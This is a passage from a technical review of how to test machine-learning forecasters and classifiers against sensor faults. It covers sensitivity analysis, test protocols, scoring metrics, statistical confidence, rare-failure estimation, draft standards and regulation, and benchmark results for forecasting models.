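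The forecast takes on the same gain and bias as the faulty sensor. If the correct readings lead to a forecast of 3.2 bar, a gain of 1.01 and a bias of 0.15 bar change it to 3.38 bar. Training cannot prevent this, because the result holds for any network h. Kim and colleagues also included a learned scale and offset on either side of the network, but these count as part of h and do not affect the derivation. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, found that the learned scale and offset did not improve forecasts.

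Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, checked the formula on two large pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Doubling Chronos-2's input exactly doubled its forecasts. Adding 1,000 to the input changed its error by 0.78 per cent, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM's deviations were below one part in a million.

They studied real changes in traffic, for which this behaviour is an advantage. If traffic rises by a constant amount, the forecast and the true value rise together and the error stays the same. If a faulty sensor adds a constant amount to its readings, only the forecast rises, so the error shifts by that full amount.

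Saied and Fleuret (2026) show in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* that if a function satisfies f(g·x + b) = g·f(x) + b, its slopes with respect to the inputs must add up to one, and their inner product with the input must equal the output. They also prove that any such function can be written in the normalise-and-reverse form. For a forecaster with RevIN, a tester can therefore calculate the effect of a constant gain error or bias from the clean forecast, but the effect of noise depends on the weights and requires a test.

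The formula does not cover faults that start partway through the window, so these are also worth testing. Suppose the pressure is steady, with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, and a bias of 0.15 bar appears halfway through the window. The window's standard deviation rises to 0.09 bar, and the network receives a large step that was not in the real pressure.

When a forecaster uses several sensors, RevIN usually normalises each channel separately. This removes a constant bias in a temperature sensor before it reaches the network, so the bias does not affect a forecast of pressure. But it also removes the real temperature level, which might have been useful. Berthelier and colleagues make this objection, and their results with PatchTST are mixed. Compared with normalisation by fixed training averages, RevIN reduced the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93 on electricity data but raised it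 from 6.51 to 7.30 on road traffic. Both results are for forecasts of 24 steps from 168 input steps.

If a sensor sticks for the whole window, the standard deviation is zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. The forecast is then almost exactly the stuck value, whatever the network has learned.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

A network's slope at one point can be a poor guide to its behaviour a short distance away. A wind turbine's power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches the turbine's rated power, where it saturates and stays constant. If a network reproduces this curve exactly for a turbine that reaches its rated power at 12 metres per second, its slope at 13 metres per second is zero, so the first-order formulas give zero output error for any sensor error. However, a bias of −3 metres per second lowers the reading to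 10, and the network's output falls to 58 per cent of rated power.

Classifiers saturate when they are very confident. Their last step is usually a softmax, which converts class scores into probabilities. If one class already has a probability close to 1, small changes in the scores hardly alter it. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran warn in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* that a confidently wrong network can therefore seem very stable. They added noise to the inputs of image classifiers and measured the variance of the resulting change in the output. Across their networks, the correlation between this variance and the error on test images was 0.65 when measured before the softmax and 0.38 after it.

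The label changes suddenly at the boundary between two classes. Suppose the best class leads the runner-up by 2 points, and the gradient of this lead has a length of 4 points per unit of input. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 then gives the lead a standard deviation of 1 point, so the label changes in about 2.3 per cent of trials. At a noise level of 0.1, it practically never changes. A tester who records only labels would see no changes at 0.1 and have no warning of those at 0.25, so it is better to record the scores as well.

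Noise spreads the output and, if the output is a curved function of the input, can also cause an error by shifting its average. The shift is about s²/2 times the sum of the output's curvatures, as in the formula given earlier for the training loss.

At 8 metres per second, the turbine's power is proportional to 8³ = 512. If the wind sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the average output is 536, which is 4.7 per cent too high, because high readings raise the output more than low readings lower it. Averaging the output over a month would remove the random spread but leave this shift, so a noise test should report the mean change in the output as well as its standard deviation.

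The curvature formula fails at the corner of a ReLU, where the slope changes abruptly. The formula gives zero on both sides of the corner, but noise there raises the ReLU's average output by 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation.

Levene and Harris looked for the limit of linear behaviour by raising the noise in small steps on five datasets. They plotted an upper limit on the noisy MSE, divided by the clean MSE. This ratio grew slowly up to a "knee", then rapidly, and levelled off as noise dominated the predictions. With noise on every numeric feature, the knee came at 0.41 standard deviations for data on cancer deaths and at 0.16 for heart disease. They interpret the part before the knee as the region where the network is locally linear, but the MSE is a poor way to find that region because even an exactly linear network's extra error grows with the square of the noise level, so the curve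 bends from the start. On the cancer data, the error at the knee was already about 18 times the clean error.

A simpler check is to double the perturbation and see whether the output moves twice as far. If it does not, the tester should sample the errors directly instead of relying on slopes. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008) gives metrologists a Monte Carlo method for cases where a linear approximation is inadequate. The method draws many random inputs and records the outputs.

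### Measuring the gradient

A tester can measure slopes without access to the weights by using finite differences. This means raising one input by a small step u, lowering it by the same step, and dividing the difference between the two outputs by 2u:

cᵢ ≈ (f(x with xᵢ + u) − f(x with xᵢ − u)) / 2u.

On the turbine curve at 8 metres per second, the true slope is 3 × 8² = 192. With a step of 1, the formula gives (729 − 343)/2 = 193. Using only the upward step would give 729 − 512 = 217, which is 13 per cent too high, so the second run is worth doing.

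JCGM sets the step equal to the input's standard uncertainty. This is sensible for a network too, because the result is the average slope over the range of errors the sensor is likely to make. Rounding can hide the effect of a much smaller step. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many large networks use, numbers near 500 are 2 apart, so a smaller change in the output may not show up.

Computing the full gradient takes two runs per input value. A single window of Windmann and colleagues' wind turbine data, with 65 channels and 96 time steps, therefore needs 12,480 runs. To find only the effect of a sensor's bias, a tester can shift all its readings together, which takes two runs. To find the effect of a gain error, the tester can scale them together, also in two runs. For noise, the tester can estimate the gradient's length by injecting random values repeatedly and dividing the standard deviation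 of the output by that of the noise. By JCGM's formula, 50 draws are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 10 per cent.

A tester who has access to the weights can compute all the slopes of one output in a single backward pass, using backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training. This method is less convenient for networks with many outputs. Forouzesh and colleagues needed 1.17 seconds to compute the slopes of their image classifiers and 0.085 seconds to estimate sensitivity from injected noise.

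### Sobol indices

Varying one input at a time misses errors that matter only in combination. Suppose a network has learned to output the median reading of three identical pressure sensors. If all three agree, a bias in any one of them has no effect, so every finite difference is zero. But if two of them read 0.15 bar high, the output is 0.15 bar too high.

Global sensitivity indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, detect such cases by varying all the inputs at once over their full ranges. The first-order index of an input is the share of the output's variance that the input explains on its own:

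Sᵢ = Var(average output for a given value of input i) ÷ Var(output).

The total index also includes the variance that the input causes in combination with others. For a linear model, the two indices are equal and follow directly from the slopes and the sizes of the input errors. For the flow estimate with slopes of 2 per bar and −0.1 per degree, errors of 0.1 bar and 1 degree contribute variances of 0.04 and 0.01, so the indices are 0.8 for pressure and 0.2 for temperature.

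When the biases of three sensors vary independently and uniformly over the same range, each bias has a first-order index of 0.27 and a total index of 0.44 for the median of the sensors. The first-order indices add up to 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 of the output variance comes from interactions between the biases.

The indices take more runs to compute than slopes. A common method needs N·(k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more, so treating every reading in a window as a separate input would be very slow. A more practical choice is to use the parameters of the faults as inputs, such as one gain and one bias per sensor. Three sensors then give six inputs, which need 8,000 runs when N is 1,000. The standard indices also assume that the inputs vary independently. If several sensors share a cause of error, such as a weak battery, the tester should treat that cause as a single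 input.

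## Running the test, scoring it and setting a pass threshold

Slopes and Sobol indices show which sensor errors are likely to matter, but deciding whether a network is good enough requires a test. ISO (2021), in an overview of robustness assessment, describes a workflow in which testers settle their goals and metrics, write a test protocol and only then run anything. This order stops a tester from looking at the results and then picking a score that the model happens to pass. For sensor data, the steps are:

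1. Choose the faults, severity levels, score and pass threshold.
2. Freeze the model, including the software that prepares its inputs.
3. Choose test windows from recordings that played no part in training.
4. Run the clean windows and store the outputs and errors.
5. Draw the random part of each perturbation, such as noise values and start times, and store it.
6. Raise the severity of one fault at a time, running every model on the same perturbed windows.
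7. Repeat with combinations of faults.
8. Calculate the scores with their uncertainty and compare them with the threshold.

Freezing the model means fixing its weights, normalisation constants, number format and rules for filling gaps. If the installed network will use 8-bit numbers on a small processor, the test should use that version. A run at severity zero should reproduce the clean outputs exactly. If it does not, the perturbation software has a bug.

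Test windows should come from a different stretch of time than the training and validation data. In their 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues cut each recording into three consecutive segments for training, validation and testing, and discarded 1 per cent of the data at each boundary to prevent information from leaking between them. In SensorFault-Bench, they also chose each model's settings using only clean validation data and did not train any model on the eight faults used for scoring.

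Testers can raise severity in fixed steps or draw it at random. Levene and Harris raise their noise level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. SensorFault-Bench draws a new severity for every window, which efficiently estimates an average over all severities. Fixed steps are better for a pass or fail decision because they show the severity at which the model stops meeting its requirement.

### Using the same draws for every model

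Testing two models on the same perturbed windows makes the comparison more precise, because some windows and noise draws are hard for every model and this shared difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one error from the other. Suppose each model's error varies between windows with standard deviation s, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.9)·s = 0.45s. With separate windows and draws for each model, it would be 1.41s, and the tester would need ten times as many windows for the same precision.

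The simplest way to give every model the same perturbations is to set the random seed from the window number and the fault, not the model. It also helps to use the same noise values at every severity, scaled by a larger standard deviation at each step. Bumps in the curve of score against severity then come from the model rather than from differences between random draws.

### Why overlapping windows are not independent

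The test segment of Windmann and colleagues' wind turbine data is about 5,173 hours long. Each window covers 102 hours, with 96 of history and 6 of forecast, so the segment holds 5,072 windows if they may overlap but only 50 otherwise. Neighbouring windows share 101 hours. Any given hour of a storm can therefore appear in about a hundred windows, and if the network handles that storm badly, those windows are evidence of only one bad event. Adding fresh noise to each window does not make them independent, because the underlying weather is the same.

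If φ is the correlation between the errors of neighbouring windows, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further step, then n windows carry about as much information as

n·(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. For φ = 0.95, the 5,072 windows are worth about 130. A tester who treats them all as independent gets a standard error about six times too small.

A block bootstrap gives a more honest figure. The tester cuts the test period into blocks longer than the correlation lasts, such as weeks, and draws blocks at random, with repeats, until they add up to the original length. Calculating the score for a thousand such resamples gives a spread of values, and the middle 95 per cent of them is the confidence interval. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) uses bootstrapped confidence intervals to check whether a network for helicopters meets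 its performance thresholds. (The bootstrap in ISO's draft standard on statistical assessment, ISO/IEC 24029-3, serves a different purpose. It retrains the network on each resampled dataset, which measures how much the result depends on the training data.)

More noise draws cannot make up for too few windows. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 between windows and 1 between noise draws on the same window. With 50 independent windows and one draw each, the standard error of the average is √(2/50) = 0.20. With 100 draws each, it is still 0.14, and the test takes 100 times as much computation.

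### Combining faults

Eight faults at ten severities make 80 test conditions. Testing every pair of faults, with each fault at five severities, would add 700 more, so the tester has to choose which pairs to test. The best choices are pairs with a common cause, such as the bias and noise that vibration produces in a gyroscope.

A network can pass a test with each of two faults alone but fail when they are combined. Suppose a gain error raises a perfect network's output by 0.3 litres per minute, and a bias raises it by another 0.3. Each gives an MSE of 0.09, but together they give 0.6² = 0.36, which is twice the sum. If the bias had the opposite sign, the combined error would be zero. For two independent sources of zero-mean noise, the MSEs would add. These figures assume that the output responds linearly. A nonlinear response can make the combined error larger or smaller.

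The software must also apply the faults in the right order. A sensor that sticks at its last reading repeats one noisy value, so the noise must be added before the sticking. Adding it afterwards would make the signal fluctuate around a constant value, which is a different fault and perhaps an easier one for a network to handle.

### Scores and what they hide

Output change is the average squared movement of the output when the input is perturbed. It can be calculated without knowing the true answers, but it doesn't show whether the output moved closer to the true answer or further from it.

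The other common scores compare errors. Performance drop is the error under perturbation minus the clean error, and degradation is the first divided by the second. Both can favour the wrong model:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean MSE | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| MSE under the fault | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Performance drop | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Degradation | 3 | 1.25 |

Model D has the better drop and the better degradation, but model C is more accurate both with and without the fault, so an engineer choosing between them should choose C. If the fault is present for a fraction q of the time, C's average error is 0.1 + 0.2q and D's is 0.4 + 0.1q, so C's is lower for every q. If C's error under the fault were 0.6 instead of 0.3, D would be better only if the fault were present more than three quarters of the time.

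Drop and degradation are still useful. The drop is the accuracy that the owner would gain by repairing the sensor. Degradation has no units, so it allows comparisons between, say, air quality and road traffic, but it depends on the type of error. A degradation of 3 in MSE is about 1.7 in root mean squared error, so a test report must state which one it uses.

For classifiers, the share of wrong labels can hide a loss of confidence. Levene and Harris replace the MSE with a version of the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, averaged over the test inputs. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 for the right class scores 0.01 and a probability of 0.6 scores 0.16, although the label is correct both times.

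#### The worst fault

With several faults, the tester also has to decide how to combine the results. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues average each fault's error over all severities, divide that average by the clean error and report the largest of the eight ratios. They also report the clean MSE and the MSE under that worst fault. Reporting these errors with the ratio would reveal the problem with models C and D.

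Averaging over severity lets the benchmark distinguish between two models that are equally bad at full severity but begin to fail at different points. It can also hide a sudden jump in error. A model whose error stays at its clean level up to severity 0.9 and is then ten times as high has an average degradation of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, the same as a model whose error is 1.9 times its clean error at every severity above zero. Plotting error against severity shows the difference.

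The worst-fault score also tends to be too high, because it is the largest of several uncertain estimates. If a model's true degradation is 1.2 for each of eight faults, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate will be about 1.27 on average. Small differences between network designs can come from chance in training. When Windmann and colleagues retrained their models with three random seeds, the worst-fault score varied by at most 0.118 in 18 of 20 cases, and by more in the other two.

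#### The multiplied score

The 2025 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues combines all its faults into one number. For each window, it divides the clean error by the error under the fault, so 1 means no effect and values near 0 mean a severe one. A tiny constant added to both errors prevents division by zero. The score for a fault is the average of this ratio over windows and severities, and the overall score R is the product of the scores for all faults:

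R = R₁ × R₂ × … × R_k.

Windmann and colleagues chose a product because an average would dilute a complete failure under one fault, while the minimum would ignore gradual losses under the others. But the product can be the same for small losses under many faults and a large loss under one. Ten faults scoring 0.9 each give 0.35, as do nine faults with no effect and one scoring 0.35. The product also shrinks as faults are added to the benchmark, since five faults at 0.9 give 0.59. Taking the k-th root, where k is the number of faults, would make scores from benchmarks of different sizes easier to compare.

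Averaging the ratios window by window causes another problem. Suppose a fault makes the error ten times as large in nine windows and, by luck, ten times as small in the tenth. The average ratio is (9 × 0.1 + 10)/10 = 1.09, which would make the fault look harmless. Dividing the average clean error by the average error under the fault avoids this. SensorFault-Bench also averages the errors before dividing, but uses the inverse ratio.

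The multiplied score also leaves out clean accuracy. Mamba, a recent type of network for sequences, had the highest clean test error of the nine models in the 2025 benchmark but the fourth-best robustness score.

### An error bound for 95 per cent of noise draws

Every noise test gives a slightly different MSE, because the noise is random. Levene and Harris therefore report a bound that the MSE rarely exceeds. For noise level σ and a small probability α, the bound ρ is the smallest θ for which

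P(MSE under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

They use α = 0.05, so the MSE stays within the bound in 95 per cent of noise draws. They estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation and treat the network as a black box. A simple way to do this is:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to every numeric feature of every test input, scaled to the feature's standard deviation.
2. Run the network and calculate the MSE over the whole test set.
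3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times.
4. Sort the 1,000 values and take the 950th.

The 950th value is an estimate and may be slightly too low. To be 95 per cent confident that the bound is high enough, the tester can take roughly the 962nd value instead. If the network is slow, the tester can get the same confidence from 59 repetitions by taking the largest value, because the chance that all 59 fall below the true bound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent.

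The 95 per cent refers to the average error over the test set, not to single errors. Suppose the errors under noise follow a bell curve and their squares average 1. The bound on the average squared error is then 1.45 with 31 test inputs and 1.07 with 1,000, because a larger test set averages out more of the noise. In both cases, one squared error in twenty exceeds 3.84. The size of the test set therefore affects comparisons between datasets, since Levene and Harris used 31 inputs for cancer deaths and 1,000 for images of handwritten digits.

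The curves with a knee described earlier plot this bound, divided by the clean MSE, against σ. Levene and Harris call them robustness curves and fit each one with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d)·exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))),

where d is the floor, a is the ceiling, b sets how steeply the curve rises and c is the noise level at which it rises fastest. They then compare the curves through an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most robust. The table compares this index with a simpler measure, the noise level at which the bound reaches twice the clean error, with noise on every numeric feature.

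| Data | Noise level at which the error doubles | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Above 1 | 0.28 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Deaths from cancer | 0.055 | 0.99 |

The model for cancer deaths has the best index, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level. This happens because the index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, so it measures only how late each curve rises towards its own ceiling, not how much the error grows. The fitted ceiling is 2.2 times the clean error for heart disease and 242 times for cancer deaths, but both equal 1 after rescaling. The ceiling for cancer deaths is also an extrapolation, since the fitted curve reaches only about 94 times the clean error at the highest noise level tested.

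The fit can be poor at low noise too. On the breast cancer data, the fitted ratio is 0.88 at zero noise, where the true ratio is 1. A tester is better off reading the noise level for a chosen error directly from the measured curve. Levene and Harris recommend the doubling point for their two regression datasets but prefer the "knee" of the fitted curve for classifiers. On the breast cancer data, the knee is at zero noise, so it gives no usable limit.

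They also repeated the tests on the three classification datasets with noise on only some of the values, chosen at random. With noise on a quarter of them, the error for handwritten digits doubled at a noise level of 0.46 instead of 0.15. This variation is useful for systems in which only a few sensors are likely to be noisy at once.

### How many trials rare failures need

A network with an acceptable average error can still occasionally fail badly. The tester therefore defines a failure, such as a flow estimate that is wrong by more than 0.5 litres per minute, and counts how often it happens.

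If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A test of n trials with no failures shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a network fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to 4.7/n and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials. The protocol should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result is good enough no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

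A good network can fail such a test by chance. A network that fails on average once in 100,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would have to fail less than about once in 585,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent. Running 600 noise draws on each of fifty windows gives 30,000 runs, but these only test how noise affects those fifty stretches of weather, and they provide no evidence about how the network performs in a storm if none of the windows contains one.

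### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting finds rare failures with fewer runs by approaching them in stages. ISO's draft mentions it briefly and cites a 2019 paper by Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar. For one window and Gaussian noise, it can work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 noise sequences, run the network on each and rank them by the size of the output error.
2. Keep the worst 100. The smallest error among them becomes the first level, which random noise reaches with a probability of about 0.1.
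3. Make ten copies of each of the 100 and change every copy slightly, by mixing it with fresh noise: new = √(1 − β²)·old + β·fresh, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Accept a change only if the error stays at or above the level. Repeat the changes about ten times, so that the copies spread out.
5. Rank the new set of 1,000 and continue from step 2, until the next level would lie beyond the failure limit.

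The mixing formula keeps the noise Gaussian with the same standard deviation, so the copies remain a fair sample of the noise that reaches the level. The failure probability is the product of the fractions. If the tester passes three levels and 60 of the 1,000 sequences in the next set cause a failure, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.06, or 6 in 100,000.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, splitting takes about 31,000 runs to give an estimate with a standard error of about 19 per cent, if the copies spread out well. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision. The advantage grows quickly as failures get rarer. At 1 in 100 million, splitting takes about 71,000 runs and plain sampling takes more than a billion.

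The method needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. For a classifier, this means basing the score on the correct class's lead over the runner-up instead of on the label. If the network has two separate weak spots, the surviving copies may all gather around one of them, making the estimate too low. Repeating the whole procedure with new seeds helps to reveal this. The procedure starts from one window, so the tester has to repeat it for others.

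### Setting a pass threshold

The pass threshold should be based on the error the plant can tolerate. Suppose the flow estimate must be within 0.5 litres per minute of the truth in 99 per cent of readings, even when the pressure sensor's errors are as large as its data sheet allows. The network outputs exactly twice the measured pressure. At 5 bar, a gain error of 1 per cent and a bias of 0.15 bar make the reading 0.20 bar too high, so the estimate is 0.40 litres per minute too high. Noise of 0.02 bar adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.04 litres per minute. The total error exceeds 0.5 litres per minute when the noise is more than 2.5 standard deviations above zero. This happens in 0.6 per cent of readings, so the network passes. With sensor errors twice as large, it fails on almost every reading. If both results are reported, the owner can judge how much the sensor can deteriorate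 before it needs recalibrating.

ISO's draft gives three types of threshold: a maximum performance drop, a maximum share of test cases that fail, and a maximum probability of failure. With a limit on the drop alone, model D would pass and model C could fail, so the test also needs a limit on the clean error or on the error under the fault.

The draft compares the measured value with the threshold, but comparing the upper end of the confidence interval is safer. If the threshold is an MSE of 0.35 and a test gives 0.30 with a standard error of 0.04, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit is 0.37. The network may well meet the threshold, but the test has not shown that it does, so the tester needs more independent windows.

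### What ISO/IEC 24029-3 asks for

Under the draft, an organisation must describe the conditions in which the system will operate and the perturbations it should withstand. It must set and justify thresholds before the assessment. If it cannot do so at the start of the project, it must do so during development, based on the network's baseline performance. Testers must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then test "meaningful combinations of perturbations". Testers decide which combinations are meaningful.

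The draft recommends new statistical tests if the network moves to hardware with different arithmetic. During operation, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and check the network against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

None of this is final, because ISO still lists the draft as under development. It dates from 8 December 2025, and BSI, the British standards body, published it as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) in February. ISO's vote among national standards bodies closed on 28 April 2026.

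### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and must perform consistently throughout their lives. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Backup systems and fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness, so the provider does not have to rely on the network alone.

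Article 15 does not set a noise level or a maximum degradation. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. An input perturbation test with a written protocol is one reasonable way to produce evidence of compliance, but the provider still has to justify the faults and limits it chooses.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

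### Aviation

For aircraft and air traffic systems, the European organisation EUROCAE and the American SAE International are writing a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It will exclude aviation's two most critical design assurance levels, A and B. Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error and which engineers often use for controllers, will not be covered until a second edition.

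*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares what the European and American regulators expect. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to define performance metrics and check them on independent data, and it includes resilience to small input perturbations and noise in robustness. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists sensitivity among six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. The FAA is concerned that the joint standard concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to evaluating the finished network.

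EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Until these rules are final, applicants for approval have to agree on the evidence with the regulator case by case. Collins Aerospace did this with the FAA for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company supplied a description of the network's operating conditions, its training data and test results on its accuracy and reliability.

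## Test results for forecasting, radio, audio and medical signals

Forecasting networks that are about equally accurate on clean data can differ greatly when a sensor fails. Windmann, Steude and Niggemann (2023), in *Robustness and Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models on Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained seven networks to forecast the water levels in three simulated tanks. On clean data, the networks' mean squared errors were between 0.28 and 0.38. The fault test made one sensor either give a single extreme reading or read zero for up to 50 of the 250 input steps. The error rose to 0.98 for a plain feed-forward network and to 15.55 for a transformer, a type of network that compares every time step with every other. The faults never affected the last few input readings, yet in one example the transformer forecast a high water level in a tank that had just been emptied.

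The errors on clean inputs did not indicate this. However, both the tanks and the faults were simulated, so the results show what can happen, not what usually happens in a real plant.

### Seven forecasters and eight faults

For SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues used real hourly recordings and simulated only the faults. Each forecaster receives 96 hours of history.

| Data | Input channels | Forecast | Hours ahead |
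|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 12 | Fine particles (PM2.5) | 6 |
| Wind turbine | 65 | Power | 6 |
| Electricity transformer | 7 | All 7 channels | 96 |
| Road traffic | 862 | All 862 channels | 96 |

Five of the seven forecasters are trained on each dataset: DLinear (a linear model), GRU (a recurrent network, which reads the history one step at a time), ModernTCN (a convolutional network), TSMixer (a feed-forward design) and PatchTST (a transformer). The sixth, Chronos-2, is a large pretrained model that forecasts new data without further training. The seventh is a baseline that repeats the last reading on the first two datasets and the last day of readings on the others.

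Each cell below gives the clean MSE, the MSE under the model's worst fault, and the degradation in brackets. The data are standardised, so an MSE of 1 equals the variance of a typical channel.

| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
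| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
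| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

The Beijing data is the only dataset on which the model with the lowest clean error also has the lowest error under its worst fault. On the turbine data, ModernTCN has the lowest clean error, but GRU is more accurate under faults and only 3 per cent worse without them. GRU therefore seems a good choice for a turbine with unreliable sensors.

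Chronos-2 does poorly overall. On the first two datasets, its error on clean inputs is about the same as, or slightly higher than, the error from repeating the last reading. On the other two, it degrades the most of the seven models.

Versions of the same network can also have similar clean accuracy but differ in robustness. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the Beijing data with three random seeds, which also affected the settings their search tried. The clean MSE was between 0.330 and 0.338 each time, but the degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. They then examined 14 versions from the second run, all with a clean validation error within 3 per cent of the best. The four that combined a wide network with a high learning rate were especially vulnerable to spikes and had an average degradation of 2.39, against 1.33 for the other ten. The validation data contained no spikes, so the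 validation error did not measure this weakness, and the version with the lowest error was the least robust of the 14.

The best model also depends on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave more weight to mild faults, PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on the traffic data, with a worst-fault MSE of 0.624 against 0.666. An owner who repairs sensors promptly might therefore prefer PatchTST, while ModernTCN would suit a road network where faults grow for months.

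### Which faults did the most damage

Faults that alter values did the most damage on the Beijing and turbine data. Noise was the worst fault for four of the seven models on each dataset. Attenuation or a constant offset was worst for the others, except that Chronos-2 did worst with a stuck sensor on the Beijing data. On the transformer and traffic data, every model did worst with a stuck sensor or missing data.

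The datasets differ in several ways, so Windmann and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the task on the transformer data. When the models forecast only the oil temperature instead of all seven channels, the worst fault for each of the seven models changed from lost data to altered values. Shortening the forecast from 96 hours to 6 made much less difference. A plausible reason is that the other six channels are electrical loads, which follow a daily cycle, so a frozen load reading becomes inaccurate sooner than a frozen temperature reading.

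The oil temperature test also shows how much degradation depends on the clean error. Six hours ahead, the baseline's degradation under noise was 7.5, compared with 1.32 on the turbine data. Yet the noise increased the MSE by similar amounts, 0.139 for oil temperature and 0.125 for the turbine. A forecast that repeats the last reading also repeats the noise in it, which adds the noise's variance to the MSE. Averaged over the benchmark's severities and the chance that the noise affects the target channel, the expected increase is about 0.13. The degradations differ because the clean errors were 0.021 for oil temperature and 0.389 for the turbine.

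All eight faults are simulated, and Windmann and colleagues have not checked whether recorded faults would rank the models the same way. They propose field studies to find out.

### Training methods that should help

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven methods for making forecasters more robust. The table shows how four of them changed the average degradation over three training runs. Negative numbers are improvements.

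| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Training with random perturbations | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |

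Adversarial training searches for small input changes that raise the error as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed inputs. It helped on the two datasets where altered values did the most damage. Training with random perturbations helped about as much, but it raised the MSE on unperturbed Beijing data by 0.020 to 0.026, compared with at most 0.004 for adversarial training. Neither method helped where lost data was the main problem, perhaps because small changes to individual values do not resemble a long gap.

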